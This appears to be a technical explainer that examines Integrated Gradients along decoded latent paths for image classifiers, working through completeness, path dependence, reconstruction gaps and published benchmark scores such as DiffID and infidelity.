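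For real autoencoders, Kim and colleagues claim only that a well-trained but imperfect VAE still helps make the intermediate images more plausible. They do not guarantee that any of these images lies on the true manifold. They acknowledge that some "may appear artifact-like", though the main structure of the object survives. They expect the benefit to weaken when the decoder reproduces the images poorly or comes from a different domain. Their main results use a VAE trained on ImageNet.

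The autoencoders come from existing image generators, and the classifiers are standard networks, fine-tuned on the pet and flower photographs where necessary, so the method can explain a classifier already in use. It takes about 5 seconds per image, a tenth of the time Kim and colleagues measured for Manifold IG. However, it has to find a new path for every class and every classifier, whereas a geodesic needs to be computed only once for each pair of baseline and input.

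## What an attribution along decoded images guarantees

Kim and colleagues say their latent path keeps the formal guarantees of Integrated Gradients (IG). The best known of these, completeness, holds on any path made of smooth pieces from baseline to input, whatever the images in between. Suppose a path runs from a black image to television static, then to the photograph. The attributions from the first stretch sum to f(static) − f(black), and those from the second sum to f(photograph) − f(static). The score of the static cancels, so the total is f(photograph) − f(black), the same as on a path through plausible images.

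The split between pixels can still be absurd. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Suppose the path goes around the square from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0) ten times, then follows the straight line to the input. On the second side of each lap, x₂ rises while x₁ is 1, which adds 1 to x₂'s attribution. On the third side, x₁ falls while x₂ is 1, which subtracts 1 from x₁'s attribution. The other two sides add nothing because the moving pixel has a gradient of zero. The straight line adds 0.5 to each attribution, so the totals are −9.5 for x₁ and 10.5 for x₂, which still add up to 1.

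When the attributions add up to f(x) − f(b), the numerical integration is accurate, but the path may still be bad. Zhang and colleagues call this property "necessary but not sufficient".

One reader commented on Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post that defends IG for studying the inner layers of networks, that we don't need completeness. A score that is the product of two pixels gives some support to this view. If the score is 1, blacking out either pixel lowers it to 0, so each pixel has an effect of 1. These effects add up to 2, but completeness requires a total of 1. The reply in the same discussion was that scores without any bound on their total hardly count as attributions.

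### Three answers for a product of two pixels

The straight line gives each pixel of the product 1/2. On the curve (t, t²), the second pixel brightens slowly at first and catches up at the end. The gradient for each pixel is the value of the other, so the path integral gives

A₁ = ∫₀¹ t² · 1 dt = 1/3

A₂ = ∫₀¹ t · 2t dt = 2/3

Latent IG, from Dravid and colleagues, takes a shortcut by multiplying each pixel's total change by its average gradient over the decoded images. On this curve, both pixels change by 1 in total and their average gradients are 1/3 and 1/2, so the attributions are also 1/3 and 1/2. They add up to 5/6 instead of 1.

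The missing 1/6 is missing from the second pixel's attribution. That pixel moves fastest near the end of the path, where its gradient is largest, and the shortcut doesn't account for this. In general, the error for a pixel is the covariance between its gradient and its speed along the path. Here the gradient is t and the speed is 2t, so the covariance is 1/6.

The shortcut also gives different attributions when the path passes through the same images at a different pace. The table applies it to three versions of the curve x₂ = x₁². The path integral gives 1/3 and 2/3 for all three.

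| Position at time t | Shortcut for x₁ | Shortcut for x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (t, t²) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| (t², t⁴) | 1/5 | 1/3 | 8/15 |
| (√t, t) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 7/6 |

In Latent IG, the pace depends on how much the image changes for each equal step of the code, so two generators that produce the same series of images could give different maps. Adding steps doesn't help, because the shortcut converges to the wrong value. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's movement during that step before adding them up corrects this and requires no further gradients.

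### Only one rule for a fixed path

Could some other rule share out the credit on the same path and be just as good? Zhang and colleagues prove that none can, given certain conditions. Their theorem concerns the product inside the path integral, which they call the trace of pixel i:

hᵢ(t) = ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t)

They require a rule to meet five conditions:

- The attributions sum to the change in score.
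- The attribution for a weighted sum of score functions is the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- A pixel whose trace is zero throughout gets zero.
- Passing through the same images at a different pace changes nothing.
- A pixel's attribution depends on the score function only through that pixel's own trace, and depends on it continuously.

They also assume that traces are separable, meaning that for any trace pixel i can have, some score function gives pixel i that trace and every other pixel a trace of zero. Under these assumptions, the attribution of pixel i must be the integral of hᵢ.

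The curve (t, t²) illustrates the proof. For f = x₁x₂, the trace of x₁ is t². The function g = x₁³/3 has slope x₁², which is also t² on this path, so x₁ has the same trace under both functions and must get the same attribution. Since g does not contain x₂, that pixel gets zero under g, and x₁ must get the whole change in g, which is 1/3. So x₁ must also get 1/3 under f. The same argument with ⅔x₂^(3/2) shows that x₂ must get 2/3.

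This argument uses only the first, third and fifth conditions, along with separability. It depends mostly on the fifth, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues defend that condition by arguing that a rule that violated it would assign credit to a pixel using information from outside that pixel's contributions. Yang and colleagues' IDGI, which keeps only movement along the gradient, violates the condition by design, because a pixel's share depends on the gradients of all the others. Someone who prefers IDGI can therefore reject the fifth condition without disputing the theorem.

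The theorem also requires a smooth path that never stops. A decoded path can stop, for instance when the code changes only the position of a bar that is too dark to see. Separability can fail if the path returns to an earlier image, because any smooth score function has the same gradient both times. The path integral still gives an attribution in these cases, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it is the only one.

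Where the theorem applies, it rules out Latent IG's shortcut for the curve, but it does not establish whether the curve or the straight line is the better path.

### What a curved path gives up

Apollo Research describes a 2004 economics result by Friedman that does restrict the path. It starts from four conditions: completeness, linearity, zero credit for any feature the function does not depend on, and equal attributions for networks that compute the same function. According to the post, the only attributions that satisfy all four are those along paths on which no feature reverses direction, and weighted averages of those attributions.

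The four conditions as listed in the post are not enough, because the path with ten laps satisfies all of them. A further condition could exclude it: if raising any pixel never lowers the score, then a pixel that rises from baseline to input cannot get a negative attribution. The ten-lap path violates this condition because it gives x₁ an attribution of −9.5, even though the product x₁x₂ never falls when either pixel brightens.

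Pixel values often reverse direction along a decoded path. When a bar slides from the second pixel to the sixth, for example, the pixels between them brighten and then darken. An attribution along such a path can give credit to a pixel that has the same value in the baseline and the input. It can also give negative credit to a pixel that brightens overall, even if the score rises with brightness. The straight line prevents both problems. The curve (t, t²) does too, because it never reverses, but it still gives unequal credit to two interchangeable pixels.

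If the classifier's gradients determine the path, linearity also fails. For x₁x₂ + 0.01x₁, Guided IG attributes the full 1.01 to x₁. Adding the linear function 0.01x₂ − 0.01x₁ changes the score to x₁x₂ + 0.01x₂, and Guided IG then attributes the full 1.01 to x₂. Under linearity, neither attribution could have changed by more than 0.01. Kim and colleagues choose their latent path by the same rule, and linearity is not among the guarantees they prove.

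The Apollo Research post adds a fifth condition that singles out the straight line: if you rotate the axes so that the input lies along one of them, that axis must receive all the credit. This is reasonable for the hidden layers the post deals with, because their axes are largely arbitrary. It is less convincing for images, where each axis is a pixel whose credit a person wants to see on a map.

### The total at the decoded endpoints

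Along a decoded path from b̂ to x̂, the decoder's copies of the baseline and the input, the attributions satisfy

Σᵢ Aᵢ = f(x̂) − f(b̂)

Suppose the classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.92 and its decoded copy 0.80, and gives a black image 0.01 and its decoded copy 0.06. The attributions then sum to about 0.74, the difference between the copies' scores, although the original images' scores differ by 0.91. Adding steps would bring the sum closer to 0.74.

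The total can also be right by accident. If both copies scored 0.1 below their originals, the errors would cancel, and the attributions would sum to the correct difference even though they explained the copies rather than the originals.

Dravid and colleagues search for a code by matching the classifier's output as well as the pixels. This brings the attributions' total closer to the right value, but it doesn't ensure that the images match. The classifier can give a copy the same score as the original for different reasons, and the gradients near the copy then describe the copy rather than the original.

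Adversarial changes show that a small pixel error can still produce a large error in the classifier's score. A smaller pixel error does not guarantee a better attribution map either. Kim and colleagues compared four pretrained autoencoders on ImageNet with a ResNet-18 classifier. The autoencoder from the image generator Kandinsky 2.1 had the smallest reconstruction error, 0.00247, but also the lowest DiffID score, 0.233. The other three had errors between 0.00275 and 0.00353 and scores between 0.254 and 0.264. Across all their data sets and classifiers, the average correlation between error and DiffID was 0.41, which, taken at face value, means that larger errors went with better scores. Kim and colleagues suggest that reconstruction error matters less than whether the autoencoder suits the kind of image and whether its code captures what is relevant to the task.

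### Attaching the real images

Enhanced IG closes the reconstruction gap with straight segments, while Kim and colleagues close it by replacing the first and last decoded images with the real ones. The sum in their method then approximates f(x) − f(b), but the path jumps twice between a real image and a decoded one.

A result by Zhang and colleagues shows what such a jump can cost in accuracy. Let Δₖ be the change in the image at step k, and suppose that the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance. If the method reads the gradient at the start of each step, the sum of the attributions differs from the true score difference by at most

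(M/2) · Σₖ ‖Δₖ‖²

For K equal steps along a path of length V, the squared step lengths sum to V²/K, which shrinks as K grows. A jump of length r adds r² to the sum regardless of K, so taking more steps elsewhere does not reduce its contribution to the error.

We can roughly estimate that share from the published figures. The autoencoder behind Kim and colleagues' main results had a mean squared reconstruction error of 0.00337. For a black baseline and a photograph with a root mean square brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the squares of 200 equal steps along a path as short as the straight line add up to 0.5²/200 = 0.00125 per pixel value. If the reported error uses the same scale, a single jump across the reconstruction gap adds 2.7 times as much to the upper bound as all 200 steps together. If it uses a scale from −1 to 1, as many autoencoders do, the ratio is about 0.7. A jump of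 this size is hard to neglect, even though these are contributions to an upper bound and networks with kinks do not strictly satisfy the bound's condition on the gradient.

Dividing each jump into small steps can reduce the error and requires only a few more gradients. Computing the gradient at the middle of each step, rather than at the start, also helps. In a test by Zhang and colleagues with a sum of ten sine functions, the error was inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps with gradients from the middle, but only to the number of steps with gradients from the start.

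With 200 steps, Kim and colleagues found that their sums were closer to f(x) − f(b) than those of Guided IG. The discrepancy was 9.8% smaller on ImageNet, 33.0% on pets and 30.9% on flowers. Guided IG can also take large steps, and the paper gives only these relative figures, so we can't tell from them how accurate either method is.

Zhang and colleagues report that the discrepancy for their flow fell from 19.3% of the score difference with 10 steps to 5.3% with 50 and 1.3% with 200. The jump to the real photograph is small because their flow reconstructs it almost exactly. An autoencoder that discards detail cannot reconstruct it as closely.

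A jump also means that part of the attribution no longer comes from decoded images, and smaller steps do not fix this. In the example with scores of 0.92 and 0.80, the segment from the copy to the photograph contributes 0.12 to the total and the segment at the baseline contributes 0.05. Both segments are ordinary pixel blends, and together they account for 19% of the score difference.

Training also tends to constrain the gradient only weakly along the segment at the photograph. If x̂ is the closest image to x that the decoder can produce, x − x̂ is perpendicular to the decoder's manifold at x̂. If that manifold is close to the data manifold, training constrains the gradient least in these perpendicular directions.

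Leaving out the final segment, from x̂ to x, would be worse for some purposes. For example, a classifier may recognise a breed of dog partly by fine texture in its fur, which the decoder blurs. The decoded path ends without that texture, so only attributions from the final segment can include its effect. A sensible compromise is to show the attributions from the three parts of the path separately. The differences between consecutive scores f(b), f(b̂), f(x̂) and f(x) give each part's contribution to the total, without computing gradients.

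### Where the path makes no difference

If the classifier f does not depend on a pixel xᵢ, that pixel has zero attribution on every path, because the integrand contains ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is zero at every image. This holds for decoded paths however poor the generator is. But it requires f to be independent of the pixel on all images, not only natural ones. For example, if features x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, 3x₁ − 2x₂ equals x₁ there but still gives x₂ an attribution of −2.

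The path is also irrelevant if the score is a sum of functions of one pixel each:

f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The derivative for pixel i is then fᵢ′(xᵢ), which depends on no other pixel. By the chain rule,

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ fᵢ′(γᵢ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt = fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(bᵢ)

Only the values at the two endpoints remain. The argument also works for one pixel at a time. If the gradient for pixel i does not depend on the other pixels, f is the sum of a function of xᵢ and a function of the other pixels. Pixel i then gets the same attribution on every path with the same endpoints, however strongly the other pixels interact with each other.

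So the path affects the attributions only when pixels interact, meaning that the effect of one pixel depends on the value of another. With two pixels, by Green's theorem, the difference between a pixel's attributions on two paths equals, up to sign, the integral of the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ over the area between the paths. For x₁x₂, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so the difference equals the area. The area between the straight line and the curve (t, t²) is 1/6, which matches the difference between the first pixel's attributions of 1/2 and 1/3. Each lap of the square encloses an area of 1, so it moved one unit of credit.

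The score of a ReLU network is linear between kinks, so pixels interact only at the kinks, and paths that stay within one linear region give the same attributions. A single kink can make the attributions depend on the path. For max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) assigns 1/2 to each pixel, but raising x₁ first and then x₂ assigns 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. A real classifier has a huge number of kinks, so different paths will probably produce different maps unless they stay close together.

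### The classifier or the data

A generator that determines the path also influences how the map divides credit for interactions, so the map may describe the generator's training images rather than the classifier.

The same dispute arose over Shapley values, which add features in every possible order and average the effect of each. Computing them requires defining the score when only some features are known. Sarpong and Commey describe two common definitions. The interventional value fills in the missing features with draws from a reference distribution, regardless of the values of the known features. The conditional value averages the score over the data that match the known features. The two agree only if the features are independent.

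Suppose two features are always equal, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally common in the data, and a classifier uses only the first, f = x₁. The average score is 0.5 and the input (1, 1) scores 1, so there is 0.5 to divide between the features. Under the interventional rule, learning x₂ does not change the expected score, so x₂ gets nothing and x₁ gets 0.5. Under the conditional rule, learning that either feature is 1 implies that the other is 1 too. Whichever feature comes first therefore raises the expected score to 1 and the second adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25.

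Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use real data sets to argue that neither rule is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. The interventional rule is true to the model because it gives no credit to a feature that the model does not use, while the conditional rule is true to the data because it gives credit to any feature that carries information about the score. An auditor who suspects that a network relies on a hospital's label in the corner of a scan needs the interventional rule. A biologist who uses a network to find which parts of a scan carry signs of disease may want the conditional rule.

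Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for using natural images in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They explained a network's decisions on handwritten digits with both on-manifold and off-manifold Shapley values. The off-manifold version evaluates the network on splices, which combine some of the digit's pixels with pixels from elsewhere. They call the network's output on such images "uncontrolled". Both sets of attributions summed to the same total, but the off-manifold ones were weaker and more diffuse, while the on-manifold ones were concentrated on the strokes and a few informative areas beside them. Most of the off-manifold attribution came from cases where nearly all the digit's pixels were already present, whereas the on-manifold attribution required far fewer.

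The last finding has two possible explanations. The splices may prevent the network from using a few pixels as well as it otherwise could. But under the conditional rule, a few pixels carry information about all the others, so some of their credit may come from regularities in handwriting rather than from the network's use of those pixels.

A path integral always credits a pixel using the classifier's gradient with respect to that pixel, so it does not give credit in this second way. For f = x₁, the natural path (t, t) gives 1 to the first feature and 0 to the second. In this sense, an attribution along decoded images is true to the model, even though its path comes from the data.

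The data can still influence the result through interactions between pixels. Suppose the score for "fireboat" is the product of two pixels, one on the boat and one on the water. If the generator's path brightens the water first, the boat gets all the credit, because the water's gradient is zero while the boat is dark. If the path brightens the boat first, the water gets all the credit. Two hospitals that trained generators on different archives could therefore get different explanations for the same decision of the same classifier.

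A path that restores the object last, as Kim and colleagues' path tends to, gives the boat pixel all the credit, even though the classifier needs both pixels equally. So a map concentrated on the object is weaker evidence than it seems that the classifier relies mainly on the object.

Zhang and colleagues warn that attributions may reflect "the generator's learned biases together with the classifier's behavior", particularly when the training images contain misleading correlations. The straight line doesn't depend on a generator, but it is also a choice of path, and it splits the product equally because it brightens both pixels at the same rate. Users can measure how much the generator's path affects the attribution by running IG along the straight line between the same two endpoints and comparing the maps. Apart from numerical error, any difference comes from how the two paths divide the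 interactions.

### Behaviour on unusual images

Critics can object that natural paths hide how a classifier behaves on odd inputs. If the classifier's score jumps for images with a strange pixel pattern, a path through plausible images will never reach that pattern, and the attribution map will not show the problem. Someone responsible for a safety-critical system would want to know about it.

The straight line is a poor way to look for strange responses because it covers only one series of images out of an enormous number, and with a black baseline they are all darkened copies of the photograph. A pattern that triggers a strange response will almost certainly lie elsewhere. Developers who want to find it should search for it directly, for example by looking for small changes that alter the score. A natural path does not prevent deception either, since the networks altered by Anders and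 colleagues had misleading gradients at ordinary test images.

The objection is stronger when the decoder cannot reproduce a feature that the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier's score is the sum of its responses to a tumour and to a hospital's label. A decoder trained on scans without labels would leave the label out of every image on its path. The label gets no credit if the path ends at the decoder's copy of the scan. If the method attaches the real scan, the label appears in the final segment and gets full credit, because the path doesn't affect how credit is divided when the two responses are simply added. Although attaching the real images reduces accuracy, it therefore protects against a decoder that omits a feature, unless the baseline also contains that feature.

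The image being explained may be unusual, like the heavily zoomed-in scans that Dravid and colleagues could not reconstruct well. The decoded images then resemble the generator's training data more than they resemble the scan. If the path ends at a decoded image, the map explains that image instead of the scan. Adding the scan as the endpoint fixes this, but much of the attribution may then come from the final jump between the last decoded image and the scan. IG along the straight line needs no generator, and the last images on its path are slightly altered copies of the scan.

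## Whether latent paths give better attributions in tests

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a photograph, so researchers judge attribution maps indirectly, mostly by changing the image and comparing the classifier's response with the one expected from the map. Manifold IG does much better than ordinary Integrated Gradients (IG) on some of these measures and slightly worse on others.

### What each measure favours

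Infidelity tests whether a map predicts how the score responds to a change in the pixels. Subtract a random change ξ from the image x, let A be the map, and average this error over many such changes:

[Σᵢ ξᵢAᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − ξ))]²

Lower values are better. The formula treats each attribution as a slope, but IG's attributions aren't slopes. Suppose an image has one pixel with a value of 0.5, the baseline is black, and the model's score is f(x) = 2x. IG correctly gives the pixel an attribution of 1, because the score rises from 0 at the baseline to 1. Lowering the pixel by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.2, but the drop calculated from the attribution is only 0.1 · 1 = 0.1, so the correct attribution has a nonzero error.

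Infidelity also depends on the size of the attribution values. A map of zeros predicts no change in the score, so its infidelity is the average squared change. If the random changes to the image are small, this average is small, and a map with tiny values can have lower infidelity than one with large values, regardless of which pixels it highlights.

Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the map that a small change to the input can cause. Lower values mean a more stable map, but a map that never changed would have a perfect score of zero. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that some sensitivity is necessary, because the classifier itself is sensitive.

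Insertion starts from an image without information and restores the photograph's pixels in order of attribution, highest first. The score is the area under the classifier's confidence curve, so it is high if the first few pixels restore most of the confidence. Deletion removes pixels from the photograph in the same order, and a lower area is better.

DiffID is the insertion score minus the deletion score, each of which is the area under a confidence curve. Suppose the confidence is 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 after restoring 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the pixels. The insertion score is then 0.69. If removing pixels in the same order takes the confidence from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the deletion score is 0.29, and DiffID is 0.40. A random order gives a DiffID of about zero, because an image with a random 30% of its pixels restored looks much like one with a random 70% removed.

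Insertion and deletion show the classifier kinds of images that are uncommon in training sets, a problem that critics also see in IG. The images are photographs with many missing areas, which Kim and colleagues fill with an average colour and Martino and Tschiatschek fill with a blurred copy.

Kim and colleagues argue that DiffID removes this bias because it affects both curves and the subtraction cancels it. That works only if the two effects are equally large, and there is no particular reason to expect them to be. With a speckled map, the deletion test removes isolated pixels all over the photograph, which may confuse the classifier before the object has disappeared and so improve the deletion score. The insertion test adds the same pixels to a plain background, where they reveal little, so the insertion score gets worse.

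### Manifold IG in 2024

Zaher and colleagues compared Manifold IG with three pixel-space methods on photographs of pets and flowers. One of them, Smooth IG, averages IG's maps over noisy copies of the input.

| Method | Infidelity, pets | Infidelity, flowers | Maximum sensitivity, pets | Maximum sensitivity, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 7.65 | 15.26 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Blur IG | 6.41 | 12.19 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
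| Smooth IG | 4.30 | 9.81 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Manifold IG | 1.86 | 3.46 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Manifold IG's infidelity was about a quarter of IG's on both data sets. The paper gives no sample size or error bars, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The cause of these gains is less clear. The classifiers were trained on VAE reconstructions, so the decoded path consisted of images like their training data. Enhanced IG, which follows a straight line between latent codes, appears in the paper's figures but not in its score tables, so the scores cannot separate the benefit of the shortest path from the benefit of decoding itself.

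The same study tested how well the attribution maps resist attack. The attacker changes a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier's output stays about the same but the attribution map resembles that of a different picture. The study then measured how closely the new map matches the original using structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical.

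On pets, the similarity ranged from 0.36 to 0.48 for IG, 0.61 to 0.69 for Smooth IG, and 0.86 to 0.91 for Manifold IG, depending on the classifier. On flowers, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 for IG, 0.52 to 0.63 for Smooth IG, and 0.71 to 0.86 for Manifold IG.

However, the attacker adjusted each photograph until IG's map changed, so IG was bound to do badly, while Manifold IG was tested against attacks designed for another method. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks could target Manifold IG. They also note that a VAE tends to remove noise from its input, so encoding and decoding the photograph may have removed part of the attacker's change. If that explains the result, IG applied to the reconstruction would be nearly as stable as Manifold IG, and the shortest path would add little. The paper does not report testing IG on the reconstruction.

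### Nine settings in 2026

Kim and colleagues tested the latent methods on ordinary classifiers trained on photographs. They used 370 photographs of pets, 500 of flowers and 500 from ImageNet, with three networks for each set. The table shows the DiffID scores. Its last column is their own method, Manifold-Aligned Guided IG, which uses the classifier's gradients to choose the order of movement in the latent code.

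| Data and network | IG | Enhanced IG | Manifold IG | Guided IG | Manifold-Aligned Guided IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, ResNet18 | 0.3790 | 0.3595 | 0.3486 | 0.3634 | 0.4637 |
| Pets, VGG16 | 0.5255 | 0.4949 | 0.4850 | 0.5556 | 0.5913 |
| Pets, InceptionV1 | 0.3438 | 0.3306 | 0.3180 | 0.3586 | 0.4309 |
| Flowers, ResNet18 | 0.1769 | 0.1696 | 0.1671 | 0.1891 | 0.2389 |
| Flowers, VGG16 | 0.3184 | 0.3084 | 0.3073 | 0.2542 | 0.3458 |
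| Flowers, InceptionV1 | 0.2551 | 0.2507 | 0.2458 | 0.2551 | 0.3131 |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 0.1358 | 0.1327 | 0.1522 | 0.2536 | 0.2707 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.2469 | 0.2436 | 0.2173 | 0.2842 | 0.3262 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV1 | 0.2020 | 0.1942 | 0.1600 | 0.2771 | 0.3280 |
| Average | 0.2870 | 0.2760 | 0.2668 | 0.3101 | 0.3676 |

Enhanced IG does worse than plain IG in all nine settings, and Manifold IG does worse in eight. Manifold-Aligned Guided IG beats every other method in the table in all nine. It comes first in eight when the comparison also includes methods without a latent code. The exception is VGG16 on pets, where IG2, a pixel-space method that looks for a path with steeper gradients, reached 0.6075.

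The results in the table conflict with *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, which describes Manifold IG and Enhanced IG as improving attribution quality. Soyeon Kim is the lead author of both papers. The table is better evidence because that description is a remark in an introduction.

Enhanced IG's deficit averages only 0.011, and the nine results are not independent because the three networks in each group were given the same photographs. The implementation may also matter as much as the path. Manifold IG's search ran for only two rounds here and probably stayed close to Enhanced IG's straight line, yet the two methods' scores differ by up to 0.034. The results are better evidence that a straight latent path gave no improvement than that it made the maps worse.

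### Naturalness and guidance

Four of these methods form a two-by-two comparison. Each method's path runs through either pixels or latent codes, and it either follows a straight line or changes the coordinates in an order that depends on the classifier's gradients.

| Data and type of path | Pixels | Latent code |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet18, straight | 0.1358 | 0.1327 |
| ImageNet, ResNet18, guided | 0.2536 | 0.2707 |
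| Pets, ResNet18, straight | 0.3790 | 0.3595 |
| Pets, ResNet18, guided | 0.3634 | 0.4637 |

On ImageNet, guidance accounts for nearly all of the improvement. It raises the score by 0.118 in pixel space and by 0.138 in latent space, whereas moving from pixels to latent codes lowers the straight path's score by 0.003 and raises the guided path's by 0.017. On pets, neither guidance nor latent codes help by themselves, but together they raise the score by 0.085.

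Enhanced IG never beats IG in the table, which suggests that more natural intermediate images alone are not enough to improve a map. But guidance combined with a latent code beats guidance in pixel space in all nine settings, by 0.058 on average, so the latent code seems to help when combined with guidance.

One explanation is that decoding helps only where the images along the pixel path look very unnatural. IG's dimmed copies of the photograph already look fairly natural, so a decoder can improve them only slightly, but it could improve Guided IG's speckled images a lot.

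Another explanation, independent of naturalness, is that an entry of the code in an image generator's autoencoder typically affects a whole patch of pixels. A path that changes patches instead of single pixels is likely to give a smoother map, whose top-ranked pixels lie next to each other. When insertion restores these pixels, the classifier receives a piece of the object instead of scattered dots.

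The separate insertion and deletion scores fit this second explanation. Of the average gain of 0.058 over Guided IG, 0.056 came from insertion and only 0.002 from deletion. Guided IG had the better deletion score in four of the nine settings, by a large margin on pets with VGG16 (0.033 against 0.082).

Two simple controls, which Kim and colleagues do not report, would help to decide between the explanations. The first blurs Guided IG's maps slightly before ranking the pixels. The second runs Guided IG on square blocks of pixels, so that every pixel in a block moves at the same time. Neither requires a generative model, so if they closed most of the gap, the latent code's contribution would be smoothness rather than natural images.

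Other differences between the methods also complicate the comparison. Guided IG moved 10% of the pixels at each step, while the latent version moved 5% of the code entries, and by a different rule. Kim and colleagues describe attaching the real baseline and photograph to the path only for their own method. If their version of Enhanced IG ended at a reconstruction, that alone could explain why it did worse, since Geiger and colleagues found that explaining a reconstructed scan instead of the real one gave worse maps on all three of their data sets.

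All the path methods in the two-by-two comparison also used a baseline of zeros, and Kim and colleagues do not report testing whether the latent code's advantage holds with a different baseline.

The main table has no error bars, but Kim and colleagues repeated the ResNet18 test with 5,000 ImageNet photographs. IG scored 0.154, Enhanced IG 0.149, Manifold IG 0.163, Guided IG 0.253 and their method 0.267. The order was the same as with 500 photographs. Guided IG had a better deletion score than their method, 0.068 against 0.076, although it had the worse score with 500 photographs.

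### Changing the autoencoder and the shape of the path

The result depends on the autoencoder. The main table uses the one from MAR, an image generator trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet with ResNet18, the latent method had a DiffID score of 0.271 with MAR's autoencoder, 0.260 with Stable Diffusion 2.1's, 0.247 with Stable Diffusion 1.1's and 0.236 with Kandinsky 2.1's. Guided IG, its pixel-space counterpart, scored 0.254, better than the latent method with either of the last two autoencoders.

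Kandinsky's autoencoder, which reconstructs images most accurately of the four, had the lowest DiffID here, though it came first on flowers with VGG16. MAR's autoencoder scored best in seven of the nine settings. Kim and colleagues don't describe using separate photographs to choose it, so the main results may be slightly inflated.

The method is less sensitive to how many code entries move at each step. With the Stable Diffusion 2.1 autoencoder, Kim and colleagues tried moving 5, 10 and 20% of the entries in every setting. Of the 27 scores, 26 were higher than Guided IG's, although they report that all were. The exception was on flowers with ResNet18, where moving 20% gave 0.185 and Guided IG scored 0.189.

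They also replaced straight interpolation between codes with spherical interpolation, which follows an arc and avoids unusually short codes. Across four autoencoders and nine settings, the arc improved 16 of the 36 scores. It helped in nine of twelve cases on pets and in none on flowers. The arc should have helped more consistently if short codes were the main reason for poor attributions, so the straight line seems a reasonable default.

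### Measuring the intermediate images

A two-by-two comparison can provide evidence about naturalness only if the decoded images are more natural. Kim and colleagues tested this with LPIPS, a learned perceptual distance that compares the features an image-recognition network computes for two images. LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distance does.

One test measures the LPIPS distance from each image on the path to the photograph at its end and takes the area under the resulting curve. The area was about 28% smaller for the guided latent path than for Guided IG on all three datasets: 0.475 versus 0.665 on ImageNet, 0.458 versus 0.631 on pets, and 0.420 versus 0.588 on flowers.

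These numbers show that the decoded images look more like the input, not that they look more natural. Perfectly natural photographs of other dogs would have a large LPIPS distance from the input photograph of a dog. A copy of the input with a small adversarial pattern would have a small distance, even though such patterns are rare in real images. Kim and colleagues themselves call LPIPS a proxy.

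Their other tests are more relevant, because they compare the path with a collection of real photographs. In one, 57% of the images on the guided latent path had classifier features within a set distance of those of real images, compared with 40% for Guided IG. A similar test with CLIP, a separate network trained on images and captions, also favoured the latent path, with a distance of 0.716 against 0.764.

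The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the average real image relative to their usual spread, was nearly the same, at 29.84 and 29.93. A measure based on the classifier's outputs gave mixed results. On balance, the decoded images seem somewhat closer to real ones than Guided IG's, though 43% of the decoded images still fall outside the range of real images by the counting test.

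All of these tests compare the guided latent path only with Guided IG, not with dimmed copies, straight latent paths or geodesics. It is therefore unknown whether Enhanced IG's images are any more natural than plain IG's, so Enhanced IG's lower scores are weak evidence about naturalness.

Kim and colleagues also treat the classifier's confidence along the path as a sign of naturalness. With ResNet18, confidence averaged 0.051 on the guided latent path and 0.027 on the Guided IG path, with standard deviations of about 0.06 for both. This is the weakest of their measures, because a classifier can be confident about a strange image and unsure about an ordinary photograph taken in poor light.

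### Dependence on the classifier's training

A map that mainly traces outlines in the photograph can look convincing without describing the classifier. The model parameter randomisation test checks for this by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones. If the map depends on what the network has learned, it should change. Higher scores mean more consistent change. On ImageNet with ResNet18, the guided latent path scored 0.625, Guided IG 0.308, IG 0.073, Enhanced IG 0.013 and Manifold IG −0.003.

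The two latent methods without guidance again did no better than plain IG. Randomising the network changes the guided methods' paths as well as the gradients along them, which could explain part of their lead. It can't explain all of it, because IG2's path also depends on the classifier and IG2 scored −0.063.

The flower photographs gave a more concrete example. Pictures of some classes, including sunflowers and sweet peas, often have watermarks, and the maps from the guided latent path highlighted them. This eases the concern that a natural path will hide features the classifier should not rely on. However, the finding is visual, and the photograph attached at the end of the path may have introduced the watermark.

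### Six ImageNet classifiers

Martino and Tschiatschek included Manifold IG in a benchmark of their own method, FRInGe, whose path follows the classifier's predictions towards complete uncertainty. The benchmark uses 1,001 ImageNet photographs and six standard networks.

Their version of Manifold IG differs from the original in several ways. It uses an existing VAE and a path of only 12 points, which it refines for at most three rounds, whereas the original search could run for 300. It averages the gradients of the predicted probability instead of multiplying each gradient by the movement during its step and summing the results, so it does not generally satisfy completeness. Its path also ends at a reconstruction, and these classifiers were not trained on reconstructions.

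The table shows their insertion scores minus their deletion scores. Because they rescale confidence to 0 for the blurred photograph and 1 for the original, the numbers are not comparable with those of Kim and colleagues.

| Network | IG | Manifold IG | Guided IG | FRInGe | Blur IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.376 | 0.363 | 0.433 | 0.469 | 0.584 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.237 | 0.208 | 0.301 | 0.362 | 0.467 |
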